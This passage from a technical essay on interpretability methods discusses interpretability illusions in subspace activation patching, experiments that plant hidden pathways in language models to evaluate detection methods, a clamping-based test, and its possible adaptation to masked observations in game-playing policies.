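A hidden pathway can also cause errors later, in a different context. In an extended version of the example, the network classifies the altered B1 as A in most contexts but switches to a third class in a context where no natural pattern would cause that switch. A researcher who tested only a few contexts could miss this.

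When an intervention makes the network's activity diverge from normal, it may change the answer through a route the network doesn't ordinarily use. That would undermine a claim about how the network normally computes its answer, but not a claim that changing the activity in this way can control the answer. Similarly, a strange mask can still prove functional dependence.

### The dispute over subspace patching

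*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a single direction can create a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. Its toy network turns a number $x$ into the activity $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $0h_1+2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Suppose $x=1$, and the patch replaces the activity's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with its value from a run with $x=5$. The activity becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes 5, as if this direction stored the input. But $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays at 0 on every real input. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$.

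They looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 small. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just as John is giving something to the other person. The model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, once in a feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and once in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They also patched only the part of each direction that the next weight matrix doesn't discard.

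| Activity replaced | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer but hardly changed the effect of the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion should be common. The feed-forward layer's activity has 3,072 dimensions and the next matrix discards at least 2,304 of them, which leaves many disconnected directions that vary with the names.

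Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion", because they regard the geometry as a fact about how networks represent information. They also object that the test for illusions rejects sound directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ carries the input, yet using its connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

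This objection depends on leaving the connected part at its original length. The formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length does give 5. Wu and colleagues are wrong that rescaling would make the sound direction look worse. But the rescaled test still can't distinguish the sound direction from the illusory one, whose connected part differs only in length and so also gives 5. The toy network is too small for the test. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer makes the sound and illusory directions swap roles.

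The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues think the intervention failed to find any relevant structure, since it flipped 4.2% of predictions when the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own studies routinely find much higher flip rates. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by noting that several parts of a network often share a signal, so one part that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it seldom flips the answer alone. I think the −8% for the whole layer is the most informative figure, because it shows that replacing all of the layer's activity, including the activity along the direction that DAS found, slightly helps the model. The 46.7% therefore can't measure what the layer normally contributes, whatever one calls the effect.

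### Planting pathways to know the right answer

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions work through a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting them are hard to evaluate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting such pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

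Each planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\max(0,\ u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the activity entering a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than $u\cdot x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them. In three designs, its output goes through new units, one existing neuron or 64 existing neurons, and activity leaves its normal range when the pathway is active. In the *in-range* design, the output is spread over 128 neurons and clipped so that each stays within its usual range. Only the combination of their values is unnatural, like a sensor and a warning light that disagree.

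Researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. If an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

Each detection method is evaluated by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

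Two methods measured the distance between the altered activity and natural activity, one using the nearest natural example and the other a flat surface fitted to nearby examples. On the pronoun task their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task. An AUROC of 0.21 means the genuine success was further from natural activity in 79% of pairs. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change in activity, while the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distances identified pathway-driven interventions better when failed interventions were included, but researchers usually want to interpret the successful ones.

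### Clamping the later layers

Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For every neuron in the later feed-forward layers, they record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the altered run, forcing each neuron to stay within its range, layer by layer. Let $L$ be the model's preference for one answer over the other (the difference between the two output scores before their conversion to probabilities), and let $L_{\text{clamp}}$ be the preference after clamping. The hidden-pathway contribution is

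$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(L)\,(L-L_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}_x|L(x)|},$$

where the median covers natural prompts. Suppose a typical preference is 4, and an intervention produces a preference of 3 that clamping turns into −2. The contribution is $5/4=1.25$, so the decision depended heavily on activity outside the normal range.

For the three designs that push units out of range, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00. The designs themselves partly produce these high scores, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because clamping a new unit that is always inactive on natural prompts is almost the same as switching it off. The in-range design is a better test. The table also shows a variant that first moves the later activity to the nearest point on a surface fitted to similar natural examples.

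| Model | Pronouns, clamping | Pronouns, variant | Verbs, clamping | Verbs, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant usually helps, but it is no better than guessing for Qwen's pronouns. Individual results are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

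Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse, as searching for an effective mask can. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS had to avoid the directions where the natural signal was strongest, at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still relied mainly on out-of-range pathways, even with the penalty.

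### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, counting a success as suspect if its HPC was above 1. For ordinary patching, mean differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model and task. Even restricted DAS gave no suspect cases in GPT-2 or Pythia. When it had to avoid only the main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was suspect.

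Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes were suspect when the search avoided one main direction of variation, and 47 of 155 when it avoided four. These are about 30% of the successes, but the method succeeded in only 6% of attempts. All the suspect cases came from interventions at the last word of the prompt. They may reveal natural hidden pathways, but nobody can confirm this without a planted pathway to switch off. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which could make the dependence look stronger than it is.

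The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push single units out of range. With planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the out-of-range designs, but at most 2.6% in the in-range design. The results therefore don't show how common the illusion is.

### Tools that use distance and effect size

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library includes a check, based on work by Grant and colleagues, that flags a patch if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activity is above 2. This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the activity normally varies a lot. The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the score by less than 10% of the original score difference between two answers, and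 pernicious otherwise.

Both steps are doubtful. If activity is normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, a typical natural example has a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt d$. The models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 dimensions per layer, so that distance is about 64, and a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. The second step then labels every patch with a sizeable effect as pernicious, but a large effect can come from a pathway the model naturally uses as well as from a hidden one. The clamping test at least checks whether the effect depends on the unusual activity.

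### Applying the test to masked observations

An input mask also changes the activity of every later layer, so the clamping test could be adapted to policies:

1. Record the range of each hidden unit in ordinary rollouts, separately for each action the policy chose.
2. Mask the feature and note the new action.
3. Run the masked observation again with every unit clamped to its range for the new action.
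4. Do the same for control masks.

If the policy returns to its original action after clamping, the change in action probably depended on activity that ordinary observations don't produce. This test would be more informative than measuring how unusual the masked observation looks. It remains a proposal, because Liu and Chen tested clamping on two-answer choices in language models and on a small artificial ten-class classifier, but not on policies. Continuous actions have no obvious groups from which to take the clamping ranges, and a rarely chosen action may have too few examples to set them.

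Their results also concern interventions that produced a predicted answer. A grey patch over the opponent's paddle in Pong isn't expected to cause any particular action, so there is no success to classify. A replacement that should cause a specific move, like the swapped scores proposed for Amidar, fits the method better. Researchers could check the adapted test by adding units that stay inactive throughout a game-playing policy's normal rollouts, then finding out which masks activate them.

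The toy policy with a status light has no hidden units to clamp, but it shows how such a test could miss a masking artefact. Most of the actions it takes with the light off are ones it also takes on ordinary observations, so the test would not detect the artefact.
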